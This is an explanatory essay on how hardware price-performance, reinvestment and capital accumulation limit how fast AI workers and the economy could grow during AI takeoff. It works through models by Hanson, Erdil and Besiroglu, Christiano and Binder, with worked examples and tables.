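# Hardware prices and capital accumulation as limits on the speed of AI takeoff

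## How the cost of an AI worker limits how fast AI workers can multiply

AI takeoff is the period in which AI becomes able to do most human work and progress or economic growth speeds up as a result. Its speed depends partly on how soon the software is good enough and partly on how many copies of it the available hardware can run. An AI system that can do an accountant's job can replace a million accountants only if there is hardware to run a million copies. Somebody has to buy that hardware, so the speed of takeoff depends in part on what an AI worker costs and what it earns.

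Writers define the start and end of AI takeoff differently. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson measures takeoff as the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measures it from a later point, human-level AI, to AI far beyond that level. Davidson counts a task as automated only if there is enough computing capacity to replace every person who does it, so his definition depends partly on the supply of hardware.

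### Compute and its price

Compute is computing capacity, usually measured in operations per second. AI developers need it to train a model and then to run it. Training is a one-off expense that a developer can spread over every copy, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. But running twice as many AI workers takes twice as much compute.

Price-performance is the computing capacity that one dollar of hardware provides. People often discuss it under the name of Moore's law, which loosely means the steady fall in the price of compute. Strictly, Moore's law is about the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years.

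The cost of an AI worker depends on the price-performance of its hardware, meaning how much computation a dollar buys. Sarah Constantin (2023) reports in *The Transistor Cliff* that the number of transistors per chip kept doubling even though the cost per transistor stopped falling around 2011 and later rose. The price of compute can still fall when the cost per transistor is flat, because designers can get more operations out of the same number of transistors. In Constantin's example, one of Google's specialised AI chips performed two to four times as many operations per second as a widely used Nvidia chip, although the Nvidia chip was made with a more advanced manufacturing process.

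The cost of an AI worker has two parts. The capital cost is the price of the hardware and buildings needed to run one AI that does one person's work. The running cost is the yearly expense of keeping that AI working, mostly electricity and maintenance. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) separates the two. It counts a server with eight AI chips, plus its share of building, cooling and networking, as about $425,000 of capital, and the roughly 12 kilowatts the server draws as a running cost. Erdil and Besiroglu combine compute and electricity into a single figure per worker, and a firm that rents its compute also pays one price covering both. Combining them hides something important about growth, as the arithmetic below will show.

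### The reinvestment growth rate

Suppose that N identical AI workers are in service, that hardware prices stay fixed, and that the only money for new hardware comes from what the existing workers earn for their owners. Let

- v be what one AI worker earns in a year,
- r its running cost per year,
- c its capital cost,
- s the reinvestment share, meaning the part of income that owners spend on building more capital instead of consuming it,
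- d depreciation, the share of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

After running costs, the N workers bring in N(v − r) a year. Owners put a share s of that into hardware. At a price of c apiece, the money buys sN(v − r)/c new workers. In the same year dN old ones drop out of service. So

change in N per year = sN(v − r)/c − dN

and dividing by N gives the reinvestment growth rate:

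**g = s(v − r)/c − d**

N cancels, so a thousand AI workers and a billion grow in number by the same percentage, as long as v and c stay constant. Growth is therefore exponential, and the number of workers doubles every ln 2/g years, or roughly 0.69/g. This model is related to the Harrod–Domar model of the 1930s and 1940s, in which an economy's growth depends on its saving and on how much output its capital yields.

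In an invented example of the formula, an AI worker costs $100,000 to equip, earns $80,000 a year and costs $10,000 a year to run. Owners reinvest half the surplus, and a fifth of the hardware goes out of use each year. Each worker's yearly surplus is $70,000, of which $35,000 buys hardware, enough to equip 0.35 of a new worker. Subtracting the 0.2 that goes out of use gives a g of 15% a year, so the number of AI workers doubles in 4.6 years.

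If the capital cost halves and nothing else changes, the same $35,000 buys 0.7 of a worker, g is 50%, and the number of AI workers doubles in 1.4 years. Growth more than triples because replacement also becomes cheaper. It now takes $10,000 of the $35,000 instead of $20,000, and the remaining $25,000 buys half a worker.

| Capital cost | Payback time | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
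| $200,000 | 2.9 years | −2.5% | none; the number shrinks |
| $100,000 | 1.4 years | 15% | 4.6 years |
| $50,000 | 0.7 years | 50% | 1.4 years |
| $25,000 | 4 months | 120% | 7 months |

An AI worker's payback time, c/(v − r), is how long it takes to earn back its capital cost after running costs. The number of AI workers grows at a rate equal to the reinvestment share divided by the payback time, minus the depreciation rate.

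The example also shows why an AI worker's yearly cost alone is a poor guide to how fast AI workers can multiply. A worker that requires $100,000 of capital, a fifth of which is lost each year, costs $20,000 a year in depreciation and $10,000 to run. A worker that requires $50,000 of capital, depreciating at the same rate, and costs $20,000 a year to run has the same total yearly cost of $30,000. But the number of workers with the cheaper hardware grows at 40% a year, compared with 15% for the others, because each new one requires half as much capital.

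The growth rate g depends on the level of c, not on how fast c is falling. If hardware stopped improving tomorrow, g would stay at 50% a year if an AI worker already cost $50,000, and below zero if it still cost $200,000. If hardware kept improving, owners would move down the table row by row and g would rise. A halt might even raise g a little by lowering d, because Binder notes that a large share of measured depreciation is obsolescence, and machines don't become obsolete when nothing better comes along. With d at 0.1 instead of 0.2, the 15% in the example becomes 25%.

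### Floor or ceiling

Whether g is a lower or an upper limit on growth depends on who funds the expansion and what happens to prices. If the money must come from what AI workers earn, and prices and software stay fixed, g is an upper limit. Owners can raise g only by consuming less, and even if they reinvest the whole surplus, it reaches at most 50% in the first example.

The formula assumes that spending produces working machines immediately, so any delay lowers growth below that ceiling. If machines take a year to enter service, last year's smaller earnings have to pay for the workers that arrive today. Growth then drops from 15% to about 11%, or from 50% to about 31%. The drop is larger when growth is faster because a fast-growing stock was much smaller a year ago.

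If investors add I dollars a year from outside, the growth rate rises above g by I/(cN). For example, if there are 1,000 AI workers at $100,000 each, an outside investment of $50 million a year buys 500 more, and growth in the first year is around 65% instead of 15%. Once there are 100,000 workers, the same $50 million adds only half a percentage point. Outside money can therefore account for most of the growth early on, but it has to grow with the number of workers to keep having a large effect. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation includes outside money from the start, since it funds new AI workers from a share of the whole economy's savings, including savings from human earnings.

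Falling hardware prices and better software also make g a floor, but rising prices can push growth below it. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that their calculation leaves out how demand would affect the price of compute. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder expects capital to "flood in" once AI can do human work, and investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive for a while. Each dollar, whether reinvested or from outside investors, would then buy less.

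The self-reproduction rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest rate at which an economy's machines and factories can produce more of themselves. It is based on physical requirements, such as how much steel, machinery and electricity it takes to make more of each, and assumes that people consume nothing. Binder presents it both as a maximum and as a "conservative lower bound". These descriptions are consistent because the rate is the most that today's production methods allow, and a low estimate for anyone who expects those methods to improve.

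### Three sources of growth

The reinvestment formula holds prices and software still. To let them move, write E for the dollars that buyers spend on AI hardware in a year, p for price-performance, and a for software efficiency, which is how much AI work a given amount of compute yields. The AI work that a year's purchases can do is Q = E × p × a. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

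**growth in Q = growth in E + growth in p + growth in a**

In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson uses the same calculation for the largest training run. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply it to running AI. They estimate that the number of AI workers developers could run grows about 25-fold a year, which is a tenfold gain from efficiency multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain from more compute.

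Leaving buildings aside, the capital cost of an AI worker is c = 1/(p × a), where p is compute per dollar and a is the number of AI workers per unit of compute. Doubling either one halves c for a buyer of new hardware, but the two have different effects on hardware already in place. Total AI labour is installed compute times efficiency, as in the model of AI research in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Software that is twice as efficient therefore doubles the work every existing chip can do as soon as owners install it, while a chip that offers twice the compute per dollar affects only later purchases.

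It is tempting to read the sum as if a halt in hardware progress would delete one term and leave the others untouched. But buyers respond to prices. Robin Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derives the rule for an investor who can buy a computer now or later. Ignoring wear and running costs, buying now is worthwhile only if

yearly earnings ≥ (interest rate + yearly rate of price decline) × price

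With interest at 5% and prices falling 35% a year, a $100,000 machine has to earn $40,000 a year to be worth buying now. If prices stop falling, it only has to earn $5,000. A halt in hardware progress therefore removes a source of growth, but it also removes a reason to delay buying machines.

### Why earnings may fall

The example's least safe assumption so far is that v stays at $80,000 however many AI workers there are. Owners will presumably put the first AI workers into the best-paid jobs open to them, leaving worse-paid jobs for later ones. Later ones also need things to work with. Returns are constant if doubling every input that can be built doubles output, and diminishing if it less than doubles output because something else, such as land, stays fixed. With diminishing returns, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and v falls.

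In Hanson's model, investors keep adding machine workers as long as these earn more than his rule requires, and the competition pushes wages down until they earn only that much. After that, if the interest rate is constant and computer prices fall at a constant rate, wages fall at the same rate as computer prices. Total output still grows quickly because the number of workers rises faster than pay per worker falls. Trammell and Korinek (2025) review a wider range of growth models and find that wages could rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

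In the invented example, growth stops if v alone falls to $50,000. If v and c both halve, to $40,000 and $50,000, growth is 10%, down from 15% before hardware became cheaper, because the running cost has not changed. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is over how fast earnings will fall relative to hardware prices. If earnings hold up, cheap hardware is enough for fast growth. If they fall with hardware prices, cheap hardware loses much of its advantage, and the speed of further price declines matters more.

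### Four views of what sets the pace

In Hanson's model, most of the growth after machine intelligence comes from computers getting steadily cheaper, so the speed of growth depends mainly on how fast hardware prices fall. Paul Christiano (2014), in *Three Impacts of Machine Intelligence*, argues that even with technology frozen, reinvestment alone would let society grow as fast as robots can produce more robots, until resources run short. Others expect better algorithms to replace better hardware as the main source of growth, since AI that improves its own efficiency could multiply the work done on a nearly fixed stock of chips. Still others doubt that chips, power and finance can expand fast enough, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may come to limit compute.

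## The view that falling hardware prices set the pace

Hanson's 2001 paper applies the textbook theory of economic growth to machines that can do human jobs. In its model, ordinary computers make people more productive, while machine intelligences replace them. Both get cheaper at the same steady rate, which Hanson assumes rather than derives from the model.

### What the economy produces and buys

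Yearly output Y depends on technology and three inputs:

**Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ**

A is the general level of technology. L is labour, the sum of human workers H and machine workers U. M is ordinary computers, and K is every other form of capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson sets α at 0.25, so 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. He sets β at 0.5 and γ at only 0.02.

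The three exponents add up to 0.77, so returns are diminishing, and doubling all the inputs raises output by only about 70%. Much of what follows depends on these diminishing returns. Hanson doesn't specify what is in short supply. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, assume it is land in their simplified version of his model.

People consume part of the output and turn the rest into capital. A unit of ordinary capital costs one unit of output, and a unit of computer capital costs P, whether its owner uses it as a tool or as a worker. With C for consumption and a prime for yearly additions, total spending is

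**Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)**

### When machines start to replace people

By Hanson's rule, a computer is worth buying now instead of later only if it earns at least (I + h)P a year, where P is its price, I is the interest rate, and h is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. The buyer gives up IP in interest and loses hP in resale value. When prices halve every two years, h is about 35%.

A human worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which is αY/H while people do all the work. As long as that is less than (I + h)P, a machine worker can't earn enough to justify its price, and nobody buys one. But economic growth keeps raising wages, and cheaper hardware keeps lowering the amount a machine has to earn. Investors start buying machine workers when the two meet:

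**αY/H = (I + h)P**

After that, competition from new machine workers keeps pay at (I + h)P. Only P changes, so pay halves every two years along with computer prices. Human workers compete for the same jobs, so they get the same falling wage. Hanson notes that this wage could drop below what a person needs to live on. People could still become richer on average if they kept their share of the capital.

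A machine that costs P and earns (I + h)P a year pays for itself in 1/(I + h) years, whatever P is. In the example of the $100,000 AI worker, earnings stayed at $80,000, so halving the price of hardware halved the payback time. Here earnings halve along with the price, so the payback time stays the same and cheaper hardware doesn't speed up reinvestment.

Wages fall only if progress makes the machine workers themselves cheaper. Trammell and Korinek also consider a case in which technology improves only the equipment that workers use. The number of machine workers then grows no faster than output, and wages stay level after the transition.

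### The growth formula

To find the steady growth rate of output, g, it is enough to know how fast each input grows. Ordinary capital has to keep earning the constant interest rate, so it grows at the same rate as output. Computers have to keep earning (I + h)P, an amount that shrinks at rate h, so their number grows at g + h. Weighting each input by its exponent gives

g = gA + a·gH + b·g + m(g + h)

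and collecting the g terms gives

**g = (gA + a·gH + m·h)/(1 − b − m)**

where

- g is the growth rate of total output (not, as before, of the number of AI workers),
- gA is the growth rate of general technology,
- gH is the growth rate of the human population,
- h is the rate at which computer prices fall,
- a is the weight of human labour in production, which is α before the transition and 0 once machines do nearly all the work,
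- b is the weight of ordinary capital, β throughout,
- m is the weight of everything computers do, which is γ before the transition and α + γ after it.

The transition changes only a and m in the formula. The labour weight of 0.25 moves from people, whose number grows slowly, to computers, whose number grows as fast as investors want.

Hanson assumes that the population grows 1.5% a year, that general technology improves 1% a year and that computer prices halve every two years. Before machine intelligence, a is 0.25 and m is 0.02:

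(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.0207/0.48 ≈ 4.3%

Output then doubles every 16 years, much as world output did in the late twentieth century. With machine intelligence, a is 0 and m is 0.27:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.104/0.23 ≈ 45%

Output grows at a continuously compounded rate of 45%, or 57% over a full year, and doubles every 18 months. Growth is about ten times faster for two reasons. The numerator of the fraction is five times as large, because falling computer prices now affect more than a quarter of production instead of a fiftieth. The denominator is half as large, because the economy can now build more of what it uses. The number of machine workers more than doubles each year.

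Humans might keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them. Hanson finds that output doubles every 27 months if a falls to 0.05 instead of 0. Human wages then rise with the economy, since people keep a fixed share of output.

### Growth without hardware progress

If computer prices stop falling, h is zero and the term m·h disappears. Growth after the transition is then 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3% a year, the same rate Hanson started with before any machine could replace a worker. A halt in hardware progress therefore removes the whole acceleration in the long run.

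Machine workers do contribute to growth. The 4.3% growth rate before the transition already includes a contribution from falling computer prices. With prices constant in both periods, growth is 2.9% before machine intelligence and 4.3% after it, so replacing people with machines still makes growth about 50% faster. But at 4.3%, output doubles every 16 years, which is far slower than doubling every 18 months.

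The table shows what Hanson's formula gives for different rates of hardware progress, with his other numbers unchanged. The row for halving every two years is his own example, and the rest are calculations from the formula.

| Computer prices | h | Growth before | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop falling | 0 | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| halve every 10 years | 7% | 3.2% | 12% | 5.6 years |
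| halve every 4 years | 17% | 3.6% | 25% | 2.8 years |
| halve every 2 years | 35% | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| fall at the 2023–2025 rate for AI chips | 40% | 4.5% | 51% | 16 months |

The last row uses an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The group found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%, which would put growth between 40% and 64%. Recent hardware progress has therefore been slightly faster than Hanson assumed, though the estimate covers only peak performance and chip prices. If buildings, cooling and power equipment don't get cheaper as quickly, h is lower.

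Progress was also uneven. Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Hanson's formula needs a steady h, so the average is the right number, but three years is a short period to average over.

Each percentage point of h adds about 1.2 points to growth after the transition, compared with only 0.04 before it. This is why half a century of rapid progress in computers could have little effect on overall growth and still, if Hanson is right, dominate it later.

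### What the price level decides

Hardware cost, P, determines when machines start to replace people, because it appears in the condition for the transition. The economy's growth rate afterwards depends on how fast P falls, and P itself does not appear in the growth formula.

With Hanson's numbers, if computers were ten times as expensive but got cheaper at the same pace, the transition would come roughly six years later, because the gap between a worker's wage and what a machine must earn closes at about 37% a year. Cheaper computers account for 35 points of that, and rising wages for the rest. Growth after the transition would still be 45%. If hardware prices were constant, only rising wages could close a tenfold gap, which would take about 170 years at the 1.4% a year the formula implies.

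The level of computer prices affects the size of the economy. After the transition, a single halving of computer prices, with no further progress, eventually raises output to about 2.3 times what it would have been, and growth then returns to 4.3%. Most of the 45% growth rate comes from prices halving steadily every two years, with each halving adding another such gain.

In a second version of his model, Hanson drops the assumption that machines become able to do every job at once. Jobs differ in how large an advantage people have over computers, and computers take over the jobs with the smallest human advantage first. He supposes the advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the scale as in the job one-quarter of the way up. If prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of the job types to three-quarters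 in four years. With h at zero throughout, the same equations give about a century.

Hanson noted that price trends would make computers as powerful as a human brain cheap around 2025. His separate projection from the history of economic growth gave about the same year for a switch to an economy that doubles every one to two years. World output was not growing anywhere near that fast in 2025, which counts against the hardware argument's timing. A late transition is not evidence against the 45% figure, though, because replacing workers also requires software good enough to do their jobs, which the model assumes.

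### When building more computers makes them cheaper

So far we have assumed that the economy doesn't affect h. Hanson gave a reason for this assumption in *Singularity* (1998), a mailing-list post responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had argued that computers doing hardware research would repeatedly halve the time it takes for computer speed to double. Hanson replied that doubling the number of people in computer research next year probably wouldn't double the pace of progress.

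The 2001 paper nevertheless tries a version in which technology improves with experience. The more computers people have built and used, the cheaper the next one is, and general technology improves in the same way as total output accumulates. Two new exponents, ψ for computers and φ for general technology, measure how strongly experience matters. The steady growth rate becomes

**g = a·gH/(1 − b − φ − m/(1 − ψ))**

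Hanson chooses φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 to match past trends, in which output doubled every 16 years and computer prices halved every two. A ψ of 0.89 means prices fall by 46% each time accumulated experience with computers doubles.

Dividing m by 1 − ψ multiplies it by about nine, so a tiny amount of automation greatly shortens the doubling time. When a drops from 0.25 to 0.241, with machines taking up the difference, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. In the original model, the same change shortens it only to 14 years. When a reaches 0.24, the denominator is no longer positive and no steady growth rate exists.

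Once computers do enough of the work, growth accelerates without limit because each round of investment makes the next one larger. Cheaper computers are worth using for more work, so investors buy more of them. The experience gained from producing them lowers prices again, and the extra output from using them pays for still more. While computers do only a little of the work, each round adds less than the one before, and growth settles down.

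This version also weakens the separation between price level and growth rate, because the level of hardware prices affects long-run growth if experience makes up for diminishing returns. Suppose that machines do all the work and computers stop getting cheaper, but general technology still improves with experience. The weights of capital, computers and experience are then 0.5, 0.27 and 0.23. They add up to exactly 1, a coincidence of Hanson's rounded numbers, so the economy has constant returns. Growth stays exponential even without hardware progress, and halving the fixed price of computers makes growth 2.3 times as fast if the interest rate doesn't change.

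Hanson treats the experience version as a demonstration and bases his conclusions on the steady one. Yudkowsky objected to a more basic omission in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Hanson's machines are only as capable as people, so the model cannot represent an AI smarter than any human, or one that invents something smarter still.

### The assumptions that carry the result

Hanson chose several of his assumptions to avoid overstating growth. When a reader asked about newer growth theories, Hanson (1998) replied that he had kept to fixed rates of progress and diminishing returns so that no one would say he had "cooked" his large speedup. This caution is a good defence of the 45% figure but a poor reason to trust the 4.3% figure, because assumptions that hold growth down may exaggerate the effect of a halt in hardware progress.

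The strength of diminishing returns matters most. With h at zero, growth after the transition is gA divided by 0.23, the weight on whatever the economy can't build. If that weight were 0.05 and general technology still improved 1% a year, growth would be 20% a year even with no hardware progress. The formula breaks down as the weight approaches zero, and Trammell and Korinek point out that their version has no steady growth rate without land. Models such as Christiano's produce fast growth at fixed hardware prices by letting machines multiply for a long time before fixed resources limit them.

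However, the comparison depends on what else changes. Hanson tests exponents 20% larger, which leaves fixed inputs a weight of only 0.076, and lowers gA to keep growth before the transition the same. Output then doubles in less than six months when computer prices halve every two years. But with h at zero, the same numbers give growth of only about 4.5%. A smaller weight on fixed inputs doesn't raise growth much if one also concludes that general technology has been improving more slowly.

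Hanson later gave a higher estimate of how much machine workers could raise growth without falling hardware prices. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he lists the ability to make workers quickly separately from cheaper computing as a source of growth, and writes that it could "easily double or quadruple growth rates". In his 2001 formula, growth increases by only half when h is zero.

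Leaving out depreciation matters less. If a constant share of machines wears out each year, each machine has to earn more to be worth buying. This delays the transition and makes the economy smaller, but it doesn't change the steady growth rate.

The assumptions of a constant interest rate and instant production leave out how the economy moves from one growth rate to another. The interest rate can be constant while growth is steady, but it can hardly be the same at 4% growth as at 45%. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson put the market return at about 3% plus the growth rate of consumption per person. By that rule, the return would be about 6% before the transition and 47% after it. A rise that large would increase what machines have to earn and keep wages up for a while. Under the same rule, his spending equation also implies that steady growth of 45% requires people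 to invest about three-quarters of what they produce.

If hardware prices stopped falling in that fast-growing economy, output would at first still grow at about 45% a year, because the next day's investment would buy as many machines as the previous day's did. Growth would slow only as the machines multiplied and each new one earned less. If people kept investing three-quarters of output, growth would still be around 20% a year a decade later, according to a calculation with Hanson's exponents, and would take many more decades to approach 4.3%.

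## The view that reinvestment alone gives fast growth

In Hanson's model, machine workers keep multiplying quickly only if computers keep getting cheaper, but Paul Christiano's 2014 argument doesn't depend on falling computer prices. A country that doubles its factories today soon runs short of people to staff them, so slow population growth holds back the rest of the economy. Once machines can do the work, factories can make workers too. Christiano argued that even with technology fixed, society could grow as fast as robots can produce more robots, until it ran into resource constraints. Those constraints would also loosen, because machines depend less on the living world than people do.

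Christiano expected this rate to be far higher than human population growth but didn't estimate it. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with an AI researcher, suggests that the whole machine economy might copy itself every few months, since some complex organisms copy themselves in days. Organisms show that fast copying is physically possible, but they don't show that steelworks and power stations could be copied that fast. Estimating a rate for heavy industry like this requires either a growth model or industrial data.

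### A growth formula with fixed hardware prices

Erdil and Besiroglu use a growth model. They ask how cheap an AI worker must be for output to grow 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate, while technology and hardware prices stay fixed. Output in their model is

**Y = A·L^0.7·K^0.3**

where L is the number of workers, human or AI, K is all other capital, and A is the general level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both workers and other capital doubles output. Hanson's added up to only 0.77.

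Once AI can do every job, savings can buy more workers as well as more equipment. If an AI worker costs c, the total value of capital is V = cL + K, where L is the number of AI workers and K is the value of all other capital. Suppose people save a share s of output Y and nothing wears out. V then grows by sY a year, a growth rate of sY/V.

Output is highest when 70% of the capital consists of AI workers and 30% of everything else, matching the exponents. Then L = 0.7V/c and K = 0.3V, so

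Y = A·(0.7V/c)^0.7·(0.3V)^0.3 ≈ 0.54·A·c^(−0.7)·V

and the growth rate sY/V becomes

**g ≈ 0.54·A·s·c^(−0.7)**

V cancels out, so the economy's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. Making AI workers cheaper raises growth less than proportionally, because savings also have to pay for the equipment those workers use.

To find A, Erdil and Besiroglu take the US economy in 2019, with $20 trillion of output, about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. That gives g ≈ 1,262·s·c^(−0.7), which reaches 30% a year if

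**c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000**

Their estimate of c combines the price of hardware with the amount of computation in a human brain. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and can perform 4 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. They assume that its owner uses 40% of that capacity for three years and spends another $30,000 on electricity. The chip then performs roughly 2 × 10^18 operations per dollar. For the brain, they use the best guess in a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, 10^15 operations per second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Dividing 3 × 10^22 by 2 × 10^18 gives c = $15,000.

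At that price, 30% growth requires saving 20% of output. Western countries have historically saved about that much, and several East Asian ones have saved considerably more. The table shows the formula's results for other costs.

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth with 20% savings | Savings needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 151% | 4% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 46% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 100% |

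The last row matters because Carlsmith's estimate is so uncertain. If matching a brain takes 10^16 operations per second, c is ten times as high. Growth then falls by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, from 30% to 6%. People would have to save everything they produced to get back to 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in this case at current prices.

Proponents of this view say hardware prices have been halving about every 2.5 years. At that pace, a tenfold fall takes about eight years, and AI that can replace workers may be further away. So the argument may rely on hardware progress before AI can replace workers, but it doesn't require any afterwards.

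### What the formula leaves out

The $15,000 pays for one year of an AI worker's computing, but c in the formula is a one-off purchase price. This makes little difference, because buying enough H100s to match a brain would cost about $19,000. The formula also omits depreciation, which has a large effect. A chip that lasts three years loses about a third of its value each year. If all capital depreciated at 30% a year, a savings rate of 20% would only replace what wore out, and growth would be zero. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a savings rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, would restore 30% growth. In the tenfold cost case with 20% savings, depreciation of 6% a year would stop growth.

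Investment also takes time to produce working machines. Erdil and Besiroglu let actual investment catch up gradually with what people save. If growth without delays is g₀ and the catch-up takes about T years, growth becomes

(√(1 + 4g₀T) − 1)/(2T)

In their worked case, delays reduce growth to 62% of what it would be without them. For an economy that would otherwise grow 30% a year, that corresponds to a T of about 3.3 years and growth of about 19%. With a T of one year, growth is 24%. They reasonably regard the loss as small compared with the uncertainty about brains and savings. But it takes growth below their own 30% threshold, and in the worked case savings would have to double to bring growth back to 30%.

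The formula covers the price of computing but not of robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000 and might become much cheaper in mass production. If such a robot worked around the clock and replaced four people, it would add $25,000 to the cost of replacing each person. With 20% savings, growth would then be about 15%.

Assuming a fixed savings rate also ignores who does the saving. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) distinguish an economy's technical ability to copy its machines from its ability to pay for the copies. Part of the money for automation may come from workers' savings, which can shrink as AI takes over their jobs. Automation becomes self-financing only once the people who own capital and AI workers save enough to fund it on their own, a point the paper calls breakaway. In their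 model, automation can move the economy towards breakaway even while slightly lowering total output, because it shifts income to those owners. Automation could therefore raise or lower the savings rate, depending on how quickly owners' savings replace workers'.

Erdil and Besiroglu themselves raise another objection, that people may find it hard to consume all the extra output without new kinds of products. When a human population doubles, output can double because there are twice as many consumers, but if only the AI workforce grows, each person has to consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people in their country would increase output enormously without any new technology. Binder estimates that giving the whole world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output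 could double three or four times before people would need new kinds of products.

The formula's weakest point may be how little equipment it assumes for each AI worker. If the hardware for one AI worker costs $15,000, the best split of capital leaves about $6,400 of other capital per AI worker, while the average American worker had about $390,000 in 2019. If AI workers needed as much as Americans have, a 20% savings rate would give growth of only 5.5%, even before subtracting depreciation. They probably need less, since much of that $390,000 is housing, shops and other capital that machine workers can do without. A better estimate would have to be based on what each industry needs.

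### How fast industry can copy itself

How fast robots can multiply depends on the industries that supply their parts and power, as well as on what each robot earns. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a robot working almost around the clock would earn twice its price each year. If owners reinvested all of that and the price stayed fixed, they could double their number of robots in about four months. But the new robots need steel, motors and electricity, so the industries that supply these have to grow as well.

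*The AI Industrial Explosion*, by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), starts from what each industry physically needs. An invented economy that makes only one good, used both as a material and as a machine, illustrates the method. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of the good as material and 5 cents to replace worn machines, which leaves 45 cents to invest. If producing a dollar of output a year takes 75 cents' worth of machines, the 45 cents can expand production by 0.45/0.75, or 60% a year, which is this economy's self-reproduction rate.

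A real economy has many goods, and each industry needs a different mix of them. Input-output tables record what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and Binder reports that Leontief used them in 1945 to predict America's 1950 steel requirements to within a couple of percentage points. Binder combines the US tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, with data on the buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out. When every industry grows at the same rate g, production has to satisfy

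**x = Ux + Wx + gMx**

where

- x is the list of every industry's yearly output,
- U is what each industry uses up per dollar of output,
- W is what it needs to replace worn capital,
- M is the stock of buildings and machines it must have.

If no output goes to consumption, the self-reproduction rate is the largest g for which this equation has a solution with positive output in every industry. John von Neumann worked out the theory behind it.

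In this solution, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%, but an industry with a small share of output, such as chipmaking, can still be slow to expand.

Binder first treats labour as free and varies how intensively factories run, because a machine that runs for more hours produces more for the same investment. At current use, the economy grows 61% a year. Binder's rates are continuously compounded, so the economy would double every 1.1 years. Keeping every machine busy during existing shifts raises growth to 77%. Running around the clock, as in a wartime emergency but with pauses for maintenance, raises it to 85%. If every machine ran for all 168 hours of the week, growth would be 138% and the economy would double every six months. Binder expects machine use in an automated economy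 to fall between the emergency level and 168 hours a week.

Binder next adds the cost of replacing workers, assuming $30,000 for a robot body and using Carlsmith's central estimate of the compute each AI worker needs. These costs barely slow growth, since Binder estimates that robots and servers earn back their price within weeks. At current factory use, growth falls from 61% to 56%.

In a pessimistic case, robot bodies cost ten times as much and each AI worker needs ten times as much compute. At current factory use, the economy then grows 33% a year and doubles in 2.1 years. At the emergency level, it grows 46% a year and doubles in 1.5 years. These tenfold increases slow growth by about two-fifths, far less than in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's compute spans a factor of 10,000, so the increase in compute could be larger than tenfold.

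### Depletion, delays and consumption

Mines and wells need more equipment per tonne as the best deposits run out. With factory use at the emergency level and robots and compute at their central cost, growth is 79%. Growth would fall to 70% if all mining and drilling needed twice as much capital, and to 50% if they needed five times as much. Most of the loss comes from oil and gas. Binder estimates that realistic increases for metals would lower growth by only about two percentage points.

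Building four times today's capital would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Switching to electricity would avoid this but slow growth, because renewable and nuclear power need more capital. At the costs expected for 2030, an all-nuclear grid allows growth of 50%, and a solar grid with four hours of battery storage allows 45%. In the running total, Binder accounts for mining and fossil fuels together by doubling the capital that mining needs, which is milder than assuming either grid.

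Energy itself would run short much later. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman puts human energy use at about 10^13 watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17. Capturing 5% of that sunlight would supply a thousand times today's energy use. If energy use grew in step with output, that would allow about ten doublings of output, or roughly a decade of growth at Binder's central rate.

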